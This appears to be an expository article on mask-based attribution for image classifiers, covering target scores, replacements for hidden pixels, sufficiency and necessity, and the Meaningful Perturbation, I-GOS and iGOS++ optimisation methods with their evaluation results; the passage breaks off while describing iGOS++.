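# Ranking image regions by their importance to a classifier: mask-based attribution and its evaluation

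## What a ranking of image regions says about a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "ladybug" or "wash basin", on a fixed list. Attribution means finding which parts of the picture are most responsible for one of those scores. In mask-based attribution, a researcher hides parts of the picture, runs the classifier again on what remains, and looks for the parts whose presence or absence changes the score most. Ordering the parts from most to least important gives a ranking.

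### Scores, masks and maps

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the usual design in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Their network took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, applied 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer, and after eight layers returned one number for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection of photographs.

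The raw number for a class is its logit. It has no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, for example, the first has a probability of 0.87. If hiding part of the picture lowers only the second logit, from 3 to 1, the first class's probability rises to 0.96. Because of this dependence, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits when they generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The target score is the classifier output that an attribution explains, usually the logit or the probability of one class.

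A region is whatever a method keeps or hides as one unit: a single pixel, a cell of a grid, or a superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike). A mask gives every pixel or region a value from 0, hidden, to 1, kept. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, allow all the values in between, which lets an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps. Something has to stand in for the hidden pixels, because the classifier accepts only complete images. This replacement, which many papers call the baseline, can be a constant colour, noise, blur or generated content. With a constant colour or noise, the masked picture is

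$$\hat{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $r$ the replacement, $m$ the mask, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the original pixel with 70% of the replacement. The average of $m$ over the picture is the preserved area.

An attribution map assigns each region a number for its importance to the target score. Sorting the regions by these numbers produces a ranking but discards the distances between the numbers. For example, if one map gives three regions the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1, both maps produce the same ranking.

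Attribution maps can come from several kinds of measurement. The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, so it measures how fast the logit would move under a very small change of colour. That can differ a good deal from the effect of removing the pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature with a large effect can have a derivative near zero if the score is flat around the picture. Class-activation methods use the network's internal activations. One of them, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where one filter responds. It weights each map by the average gradient of the target logit over that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative sums to zero. The result shows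 where the filters that favour the class are active, on a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells for the VGG network). Sliding occlusion measures the effect of removing one part of the picture at a time. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball". Mask methods measure the effect of removing a whole set of regions at once, and they search for the set instead of moving a square of fixed size.

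### Enough for the score, needed by it, or earlier in the order

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that most attribution methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important. This matters because a bright patch on a map can mean at least three things: the patch is enough to produce the score, the classifier needs it to produce the score, or it ranks above some other patch. These are separate facts about the classifier, and a highlighted patch may fail a test that readers assume it passes. For example, an older method highlighted the back bumper in one picture of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi hid the bumper, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

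The claim that a region is enough is sufficiency. Write $S$ for a set of regions, $f(x)$ for the target score on the whole picture, and $f_S(x)$ for the score when the picture keeps only $S$ and the replacement fills the rest (averaged over many draws if the replacement is random). In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), $S$ is sufficient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if

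$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$$

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, start from the label instead of the score. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier still chooses the original class when everything else is hidden, and no smaller part of the set gives the same result. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), the second condition is needed because a set with redundant pixels would suffice for the classification without explaining it.

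The two definitions can give very different answers. Kelly and Chockler show a picture that ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, labels "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. Their sufficient set keeps that label with a confidence of only 0.04, so it passes the test on the label but would fail any strict test on the score. The sufficient sets they found with ReX, a search tool that needs only the classifier's outputs, averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the picture. This average is across ResNet50, a second convolutional network, and one vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another).

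Adding more of the original picture to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", as it does the whole picture. With 10 or 20 more original pixels (the paper gives both figures), the label changes to a young newt. Sufficiency therefore applies to an exact set, and we can infer little from it about the larger sets that contain that set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set super-sufficient if it stays sufficient no matter what else is kept from the picture.

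The test for necessity does the reverse, hiding $S$ and keeping everything else. Under the same paper's definition, $S$ is necessary if the score on the remainder falls to within $\epsilon$ of the score with the whole picture replaced. Kelly and Chockler require only that the classifier no longer choose the original class.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* illustrates the difference between sufficiency and necessity with a convolutional network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient set marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary set included at least part of every one. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if either of two haemorrhages is enough for a positive result, neither is necessary on its own. In a scan with haemorrhages in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set contained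 only those on the left. Hiding the haemorrhages on both sides brought the output to about 0.64, the network's output for the average scan.

The same experiment compared several established attribution methods on 20 scans and, in a second test, on 100 photographs of smiling faces. Many of these methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. The paper's own explainers did find necessary sets, as expected, because they optimise the quantity that the test measures. The failure of the established methods is more informative, though the samples are small.

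Mask methods usually search for either a sufficient region or a necessary one. They use a preservation objective to find a small region that keeps the target score high when everything else is hidden, or a deletion objective to find a small region that lowers the score when hidden. A region can be both sufficient and necessary, but it may have to be much larger. Kelly and Chockler constructed regions that keep the class when shown alone, lose it when hidden, and also match the classifier's confidence on the original picture. With ReX, these regions covered about 53% of the picture on average, compared with 4% for regions that only had to keep the class when shown alone.

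A mask of zeros and ones divides an image's regions into two groups but doesn't order the regions within either group. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) notes that earlier networks that learned to output masks could classify a feature as important or unimportant, but could not reliably pick out the *k* most important features for a given *k*. A ranking gives the top *k* regions for every *k*, but it has no cut-off, so it doesn't show whether the first three regions are enough or the first ten are needed.

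Running the classifier while revealing or removing regions in ranked order supplies the missing information. Kelly and Chockler revealed pixels from the top of a ranking until the classifier again predicted the original class. This took about 4% of the picture on average with ReX's rankings and about 14% with those of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered versions of one picture. Insertion and deletion curves go further and track the target score through the whole ranking. Using one ranking for every set size has another limitation, because it can give the best set at each size only if those sets are nested, each containing all the smaller ones.

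A ranking also depends on what the hidden parts are compared with. Sarpong and Commey give an example with the score $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input (1, 1). The Integrated Gradients method starts from a reference input and credits each feature with its change from the reference, multiplied by the average derivative along the straight line to the actual input. From the reference (0, 0), both features grow together, each derivative averages one half, and the credits are (½, ½). From the reference (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, its derivative is always 1, and the credits are (0, 1). Changing the reference turns a tie into a strict order, although both calculations are correct. Larger comparisons also find disagreement between rankings. The survey cites Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations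 of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical orders.

### A four-region example

The scores below are invented for one picture with four regions, A, B, C and D. Each entry is the target score, here a probability, when only the named regions are visible and a fixed replacement hides the others.

| Regions kept | Target scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | A 0.40; B 0.20; C 0.15; D 0.05 |
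| Two | AB 0.50; AC 0.45; AD 0.40; BC 0.80; BD 0.20; CD 0.15 |
| Three | ABC 0.95; ABD 0.50; ACD 0.45; BCD 0.75 |
| All four | ABCD 0.90 |

The score is 0.20 with B alone, 0.15 with C alone, and 0.80 with both. A real classifier could behave this way if each region held half of a shape that its filters detect only when whole. Adding D to A, B and C lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, much as the bumper did in the picture of the truck.

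Four regions have 16 subsets, so a small table can hold them all. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions and about 563 trillion subsets, too many to run a classifier on each. Ranking the regions of a real picture therefore requires a search. A researcher first chooses the target score and the replacement, which together determine every number such a table would contain. The researcher then searches for masks with a small area that keep the score high or bring it down. The ranking comes from these masks, or from a procedure that works directly on whole orderings of the regions, and the researcher then tests it against the classifier.

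## Choosing the score to explain and the replacement for hidden pixels

Changing either the target score or the replacement for hidden pixels can change how the regions rank, even with the same image and classifier.

### The target score and its rivals

Suppose the three classes in the earlier example, with logits 5, 3 and 1, are dog, tennis ball and cat, and the photograph shows a dog with a ball. The invented numbers below show how the scores could change when one region at a time is hidden. The log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of dog.

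| Hidden region | Logits (dog, ball, cat) | Probability of dog | Log-odds of dog | Dog logit minus ball logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 2 |
| The ball | 5, 1, 1 | 0.96 | 3.31 | 4 |
| The dog's face | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| The sky | 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 2 |

Hiding the ball raises the probability of dog only because the ball's logit falls. Hiding the sky lowers all three logits by 2, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Ranking the regions by how far the dog logit falls therefore puts the sky first, the face second and the ball last. If the ranking uses the probability of dog instead, the face comes first, the sky has no effect, and the ball counts as evidence against dog. The same ambiguity affects Fong and Vedaldi's result for a truck bumper. They reported softmax probabilities, so the rise they found when they hid the bumper could have come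 from a rise in the truck logit or a fall in a rival's logit.

The sky example is one case of a general rule. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every logit, even an amount that varies with the picture, leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged. The addition can still change the gradients of the logits a great deal. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that give identical probabilities for a picture and its close neighbours but very different logit maps. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) raises the same problem for class-activation maps that explain a single logit, and proposes maps that contrast a class with its competitors.

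Probabilities have a weakness of their own, which shows in the derivatives of the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_i} = -p_c\,p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

At a probability of 0.87 the first derivative is about 0.12, but at 0.999 it is 0.001, so an optimiser that starts from a confidently classified picture has almost no slope to follow. For this reason Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, which take the gradient at one point, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. Their arguments concern gradient methods, but a mask search that begins with the whole picture visible should have the same problem in its first steps.

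Log-odds avoid both difficulties. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used them as the target score for their masks. For a softmax classifier,

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = s_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c}\exp(s_j)$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the score, and the derivative with respect to the class's own logit is always 1. The score still depends on the other classes' logits, so hiding the ball still raises it.

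The influence of other classes is a particular problem under a deletion objective, because a mask can lower the target class's probability by raising that of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, without hiding the object. Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why their deletion masks contained more artefacts than their preservation masks. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) does the reverse search, looking for pixels whose blurring *raises* the score of a class. If that score is a probability, the search can succeed just by hiding an object of another class.

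A researcher may want to explain why a classifier favors one class over a particular rival, such as "dog" over "tennis ball". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this by taking the logit of one class minus the logit of another as its target. It credits concepts instead of image regions, but a mask search can use the same target. The probability compares a class more loosely, with all the others at once. In the derivatives above, each rival's weight is proportional to its own probability, so the closest competitors count most. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) considers the main value of the work it re-examined to be this weighted contrast between classes, which comes from explaining the softmax output and not the logit.

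Explanations of logits and of probabilities may differ less in practice than in a three-class example. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the difference between the two shrinks as the number of classes increases.

One must also choose which class's score to explain. Fong and colleagues used the logit of the true class, while a worked example in the survey by Sarpong and Commey uses the logit of the predicted class. These are the same when the classifier is right. If it labels the dog "tennis ball", a mask for the predicted class shows what supported the mistake, and a mask for the true class shows the evidence for a dog that was outweighed. For one test of how well masks locate objects, Fong and Vedaldi lowered the probabilities of the top five classes together, so that moving probability among the five brought no benefit.

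### What each replacement leaves behind and what it adds

A replacement should remove the evidence in the hidden region without adding new evidence. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off between these aims, since methods that remove more information also tend to introduce more artefacts.

Black removes colour and texture but preserves the outline of the hidden region, so a tight black patch over a dog still has the shape of a dog. Black also leaves pixels that were already black unchanged, so blacking them out can never show that they matter. The patch itself, with its hard edges, adds a false cue. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards maze, crossword puzzle and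 carton. For one picture of a flatworm, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they removed.

Mean colour, usually close to grey, is less extreme than black on average, but it also leaves the outline visible and creates sharp edges wherever the surroundings are not grey. When Fong and Vedaldi optimised a deletion mask with a constant colour on a picture of a pole, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left the pole unchanged.

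Noise breaks up the detail inside the region, though the outline survives as a change of texture. It also adds strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and the early filters of a convolutional network can respond to these as if they were edges. Fong and Vedaldi found that masks could create artefacts more easily with noise or a constant colour than with blur.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This removes fine details, such as a bird's markings, but keeps broad patches of colour and light. A blurred blue sky still looks like a blue sky, so a mask may miss its importance to the classifier. Blur makes fewer hard edges, but a smooth patch in a sharp photograph is itself unusual. Stronger blur removes more information, but a very strong blur is close to a constant colour and has the same faults.

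In these four cases a mask value of 0.5 mixes the original and the replacement equally. With blur, the mixture keeps every fine line at reduced contrast, and a network may still recognise the object. Fong and colleagues avoid this by letting the mask set the strength of the blur at each pixel $u$:

$$\hat{x}(u) = \frac{\sum_v g_\sigma(u-v)\,x(v)}{\sum_v g_\sigma(u-v)}, \qquad g_\sigma(d) = e^{-\|d\|^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\max}\,(1-m(u))$$

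A pixel stays sharp where the mask is 1 and gets the full blur where it is 0. At 0.5 the blur is half as wide, so as the mask value falls, fine detail disappears before coarser shapes. (The formula printed in the 2017 paper by Fong and Vedaldi makes the blur strength proportional to $m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that the mask is meant to keep.) To save time, the method prepares increasingly blurred copies of the image and interpolates between them. As with ordinary blur, a fully hidden pixel still contains the colours of its surroundings.

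Generated infill uses a second network to fill the hidden region with content that fits the visible pixels. It produces the fewest obvious edges, but it may restore the evidence that the mask removed. If half a bicycle is visible, a good generator can fill in the other half. It can also add something new that happens to favour another class.

### Masks found with generated infill

Chang and colleagues justify generated infill by treating hidden pixels as unobserved. The score of the visible part is then an average over everything that could plausibly fill the rest:

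$$p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{hidden}} \sim p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}, x_{\text{hidden}})\,\big]$$

Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so a generative model approximates it. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of staying visible. It draws masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, fills in the hidden pixels with the generative model, scores the results, and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form the attribution map. The masks are binary because the generator needs a definite set of pixels to fill in. When the researchers combined the same generator with a mask of values between zero and one, they had to choose a cut-off first, and the results varied widely with that choice.

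They ran the search on ResNet with six replacements and a preservation objective, and compared the masks on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. For their main measure, they drew the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged its contents to full size and classified them. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower is better. A box covering half the picture with a probability of 0.5 scores 0. The second measure is the share of pictures in which the box fails to match any human-drawn box.

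| Replacement during the search | Box size against probability | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Generative adversarial network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. A generative adversarial network is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. Changing only the replacement method changed the first measure by more than 0.8. The adversarial network scored best on that measure and worst on the second. Chang and colleagues explain that the search selects small areas when it uses this network, and these need not fill a box that a person drew around the whole object. The first measure rewards small regions that the classifier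 can still recognise, but it doesn't show whether the mask left out other evidence that the classifier used.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) criticises that omission. If a generator predicts a hidden pixel correctly, hiding it changes nothing, and the pixel receives no importance however much the classifier relied on it. Consistent with this concern, Chang and colleagues found that when they removed random pixels from 1,000 pictures, the correct class kept a higher probability if the two trained generators filled the gaps than if mean colour, blur or noise did. They counted this in favour of the generators, since random removal should leave the object recognisable, but it would also happen if the generators restored the missing evidence.

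Popescu and colleagues therefore used knockoffs, a tool from statistics. A knockoff is a variable that can be swapped with the original without changing the joint distribution of the data. It adds no information about the label beyond what the original data contain, and it should resemble the original as little as these conditions allow. To make a knockoff of an image, they set a pixel to zero, passed the image through a variational autoencoder, kept the new value for that pixel, and moved on to the next. They then used the knockoff image as the replacement in the FIDO search.

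They tested the idea only on handwritten digits, using a ResNet-18 classifier and 2,966 correctly classified images. Under a preservation objective, with the maps thresholded at 0.5, the box measure (lower is better) averaged −0.391 for knockoffs, −0.334 for ordinary generated infill and −0.228 for the plain background value. At a threshold of 0.4, ordinary infill scored better than knockoffs, with −0.440 against −0.418. Results also varied by digit, with knockoffs doing much better on 0, 3 and 8 and ordinary infill doing better on most of the others.

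For pairs such as 3 and 8, maps made with knockoffs highlighted whole strokes whose addition or removal would turn one digit into the other, while maps made with ordinary infill often marked a few pixels at the ends or curves. But if the knockoff happened to be another example of the same digit, the map no longer showed what to change. Popescu and colleagues conclude that ordinary infill misses important pixels. The maps are consistent with that, but the experiment cannot show how many it misses, because there is no record of which pixels a classifier uses. Knockoff maps also measure something slightly different. A blank area can receive a high value because a stroke there would change the class, even though the area contains nothing that supported the original answer.

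### The objection that masked pictures are strange

A classifier learns from whole photographs, so it has to extrapolate when part of one is replaced with grey. Its score might then drop because the image looks unfamiliar, not because evidence is missing. Jain and colleagues found some support for this concern. ResNet-50 changed its prediction quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first, and by the time they had hidden a quarter of the picture, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. They also ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these regions agreed barely more than randomly selected ones would.

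The most direct way to make masked images less unfamiliar to the classifier is to fill the hidden region with realistic content. Chang and colleagues do this on the grounds that a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is ill-defined. The explanation then depends on a second model, and they accept that their method can be no better than that model's ability to predict what belongs in the hidden region.

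Another option is to retrain the classifier on masked pictures. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares removed at random, and it then kept its predictions through much more masking. But retraining a classifier already in use produces a different network, whose important regions may differ from those of the original. (Retraining is also used to test rankings, which raises further difficulties.) A third option is available for vision transformers, which can leave out some of a picture's patches. In the same study, a small vision transformer usually kept its original class or chose a related one when patches were missing. Convolutional networks can't leave out patches because they need a complete grid of pixels.

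One can also reject the premise. Sarpong and Commey hold that dependence on the replacement is correct behaviour if the researcher states the replacement and does not present the result as the only possible one. They distinguish two meanings of absence, with $S$ the visible regions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

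One way to replace hidden pixels is to fill them with reference values, such as black, noise or pixels from unrelated photographs, regardless of what the rest of the picture contains. Another is to average over pictures that match the visible part, as generated infill is meant to do. The two methods agree only if the regions are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph never are.

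This last reply works for a narrow claim. "The dog logit falls by 3 when this square turns grey" is true of the network, however odd the grey square looks. But it doesn't show that the network recognised the dog by what was in the square, because the new edges might have caused the fall. The stronger claim requires evidence that the effect persists when the replacement changes. Fong and Vedaldi provided some evidence of this. They took masks learned with blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 pictures, replacing the masked pixels with blur, noise or a constant colour. All three replacements lowered the class probability quickly.

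### Recording the two choices

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist in which researchers state the exact output they explain, what counts as a feature, the reference, and what absence means. For masks, a workable rule is to write these down before the search starts, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the masked picture and its score. Writing only "blur" is not enough, because Fong and Vedaldi's blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the survey's worked example uses 30.

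A sufficient entry might read: "Logit of the predicted class, before softmax; 7 by 7 grid; picture of 224 by 224 pixels; Gaussian blur with a maximum standard deviation of 10 pixels, strength set by the mask." If the replacement comes from noise or a generator, the entry should add the distribution or the model, the number of draws and the random seed. It should also give the target score for the untouched picture and for the fully replaced one, because a drop of 2 is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how far the score could fall. The researcher should then repeat the search with a second replacement that has different faults, such as mean colour if the first was blur, and record which of the top regions stay the same.

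## Optimising a mask for a single image

Once a researcher has chosen a target score and a replacement, finding an important region becomes a minimisation problem. Fong and Vedaldi formulated this problem in 2017 and called their method Meaningful Perturbation. The later methods I-GOS, iGOS++ and SEAMS keep the basic idea and change the parts that tend to fail.

### The loss and what each term prevents

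In its simplest form, the deletion objective adds a penalty on the hidden area to the target score:

$$\min_m \; f(\hat{x}) + \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big)$$

The score term favours masks that hide whatever supports the class, so without the penalty the best mask could hide the whole picture. The preservation objective instead minimises $-f(\hat{x}) + \lambda_1 \sum_u m(u)$, and without its penalty the best mask could keep the whole picture.

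Fong and Vedaldi minimise the loss by gradient descent. With a constant colour or noise as the replacement, the derivative of the score with respect to one mask value is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m(u)} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{x}_k(u)}\,\big(x_k(u) - r_k(u)\big)$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. This is the ordinary pixel gradient, taken at the masked picture and multiplied by the difference between the original and the replacement. A single step from the unmasked picture would add little to a gradient map. Over 300 steps, however, each change to the mask can depend on what the mask already hides. If two parts of the picture are redundant, the derivative for one may become large only after the other has gone.

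The full loss has two more ingredients and a change of resolution:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\Phi(x_\tau, M))\big]$$

Here $m$ is a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, $M$ is $m$ enlarged to the size of the image, $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by $\tau$ pixels, and $\Phi$ applies the mask and the replacement.

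The term with $\lambda_2$ is the total-variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the value used in the paper, a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while the same change in four equal steps adds 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The penalty therefore suppresses hard edges and strong speckle. It has much less effect on faint patterns, because a step of 0.03 adds only about 0.00003.

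The coarse grid restricts both faint and strong patterns. It has 784 adjustable values, whereas a full-size mask for a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge the grid eightfold and smooth it with a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels, so $M$ can't contain very fine detail.

The method shifts the image randomly by 0 to 3 pixels under the mask and averages the loss over these shifts. A mask pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels therefore loses much of its effect.

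Gradient descent can stop in a poor local minimum, so the starting mask matters. In their supplement, Fong and Vedaldi report that hiding a disc in the centre of the picture worked better than starting from random values or uniform masks of 0, 0.5 and 1. They choose the smallest radius that takes the score at least 99% of the way from its original value to its value for a fully blurred picture. If no disc is large enough, the search starts with everything hidden. They also soften the disc's edge to avoid triggering artefacts. During optimisation, the size penalty pushes hidden cells back towards visible, while the score term opposes this wherever it would raise the class score.

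The deletion objective gave better maps than the preservation objective in the examples compared. The proposed explanation is that a picture always has some positive evidence to delete, but amplifying the evidence in a low-scoring picture may be hard without creating artefacts. Numerical instability also affected a few preservation masks.

The method can identify important regions that a person wouldn't guess. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object separately and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classification by GoogLeNet, the convolutional network they were explaining. Some of the training pictures for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars, which may explain the result. In another test, on 3,558 animal pictures, the masks gave more importance to eyes than to feet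 in all 76 classes.

### Masks that work like adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, often too faint to see, that someone computes in order to alter a classifier's output. Rewriting the masked picture shows how close mask optimisation comes to the same thing:

$$\hat{x} = x + (1-m)\odot(r - x)$$

Masking adds a change to the original image, and minimising the deletion objective means finding a small change that lowers the class score. The only other restriction is that every pixel must move towards its replacement. The size penalty doesn't rule out a faint pattern, because lowering all 784 mask cells from 1 to 0.97 adds about the same penalty as hiding 24 cells completely. An unconstrained mask can therefore spread small changes over the whole picture, which together may remove the class from the output while the object remains clearly visible.

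Fong and Vedaldi show this happening to a picture of a cup. When they used weak penalties and applied blur, noise and a constant colour together, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. GoogLeNet then misclassified the picture, but the swirls don't show how it normally recognises cups. A finer mask makes the problem worse because it gives the optimiser more values to combine into such a pattern, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group behind I-GOS.

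Speckle that follows no part of the object is the easiest sign of an adversarial mask to see. Such a mask may also lose its effect with another replacement or on another network, because it depends on one combination of pixels and weights. Different starting masks may also lead to different patterns. None of these signs is conclusive. Two networks can rely on different evidence, and one network can have several ways to recognise the same picture. The retrospective describes a search of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, for regions that keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such region, even when the regions could share at most one cell. On these pictures, two starting masks could lead to two different final masks that are both correct.

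A more direct check is to show the classifier only the pixels that the mask selected. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, give the example of a daddy longlegs. A mask may lower the score just by breaking each leg in one place, but the small pieces of leg it selects are not enough for the network to recognise the animal. The deletion score then looks excellent, but the insertion score is poor.

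### Following a path to the replaced picture

I-GOS, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps the deletion loss but changes the direction in which the mask moves. The search already has one useful piece of information, which is that the fully replaced picture should have a very low target score. The ordinary gradient ignores this and follows the slope at the current mask. I-GOS averages gradients along the straight line from the current mask to a mask of zeros:

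$$\nabla^{IG} f(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(\Phi(x, \tfrac{s}{S}\,m)\big)}{\partial m}$$

With $S = 20$, the usual value, the classifier processes 20 versions of the picture between its current masked state and complete replacement. The penalties contribute their ordinary gradients, which keep the mask from moving to zero everywhere. Because each averaged gradient takes a lot of computation, I-GOS starts with a large step and shortens it until the loss falls by enough. It needs about 13 steps on average. Qi and colleagues can't prove that the procedure converges, and they sometimes saw it stop in a local minimum.

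To guard against adversarial masks, they blur the replacement heavily enough to bring the target score close to zero, keep the total-variation penalty, and add different random noise to the picture at each point on the path. They also tested the method on VGG19, a convolutional network, removing some of its parts in turn. In the table, the deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average as pixels are added to a blurred picture in the same order, so higher is better.

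| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly but the insertion score falls sharply, as one would expect from an adversarial mask. A researcher who looked only at deletion would prefer this worse version. The noise has a large effect on the fine mask but hardly any on the coarse one, which suggests that the coarse grid already does most of what the noise does to prevent adversarial masks.

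Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with Fong and Vedaldi's method on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. With ResNet50 and a 224 by 224 mask, I-GOS raised insertion from 0.496 to 0.585, lowered deletion from 0.047 to 0.042 and cut the time per picture from 17 seconds to 6. With a 7 by 7 mask, it raised insertion from 0.600 to 0.663 and lowered deletion from 0.226 to 0.161. Grad-CAM reached 0.652 and 0.168 at that resolution in less than a second, so I-GOS is only slightly better where Grad-CAM is available and is mainly useful at finer resolutions. The search and the tests used the same blurred replacement, so we can't tell from these scores whether the masks work with another one.

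I-GOS usually worked badly when the class probability was below 0.01 or the classifier was wrong. In one failure, the insertion curve stayed flat until almost all the pixels had been restored. The path gradient also did not remove the problem of local minima. The retrospective found that a direct search over combinations of cells did clearly better than I-GOS on a 7 by 7 grid. For about 80% of the images, the search found a sufficient region covering at most 20% of the picture. Such a search is much harder on a fine grid, where gradients are still useful.

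### Asking for insertion and deletion together

I-GOS optimises the mask only for deletion. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020) includes both deletion and insertion in the loss, so the selected region has to lower the classifier's score when hidden and keep it high when shown alone. A few narrow strips across an animal's legs could meet the deletion requirement but would fail the insertion one.

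Khorram and colleagues optimise one mask for deletion and another for insertion, and tie them together by multiplying them. The size and smoothness penalties apply to the product. They also replace ordinary total variation with a version that takes the picture's own colours into account:

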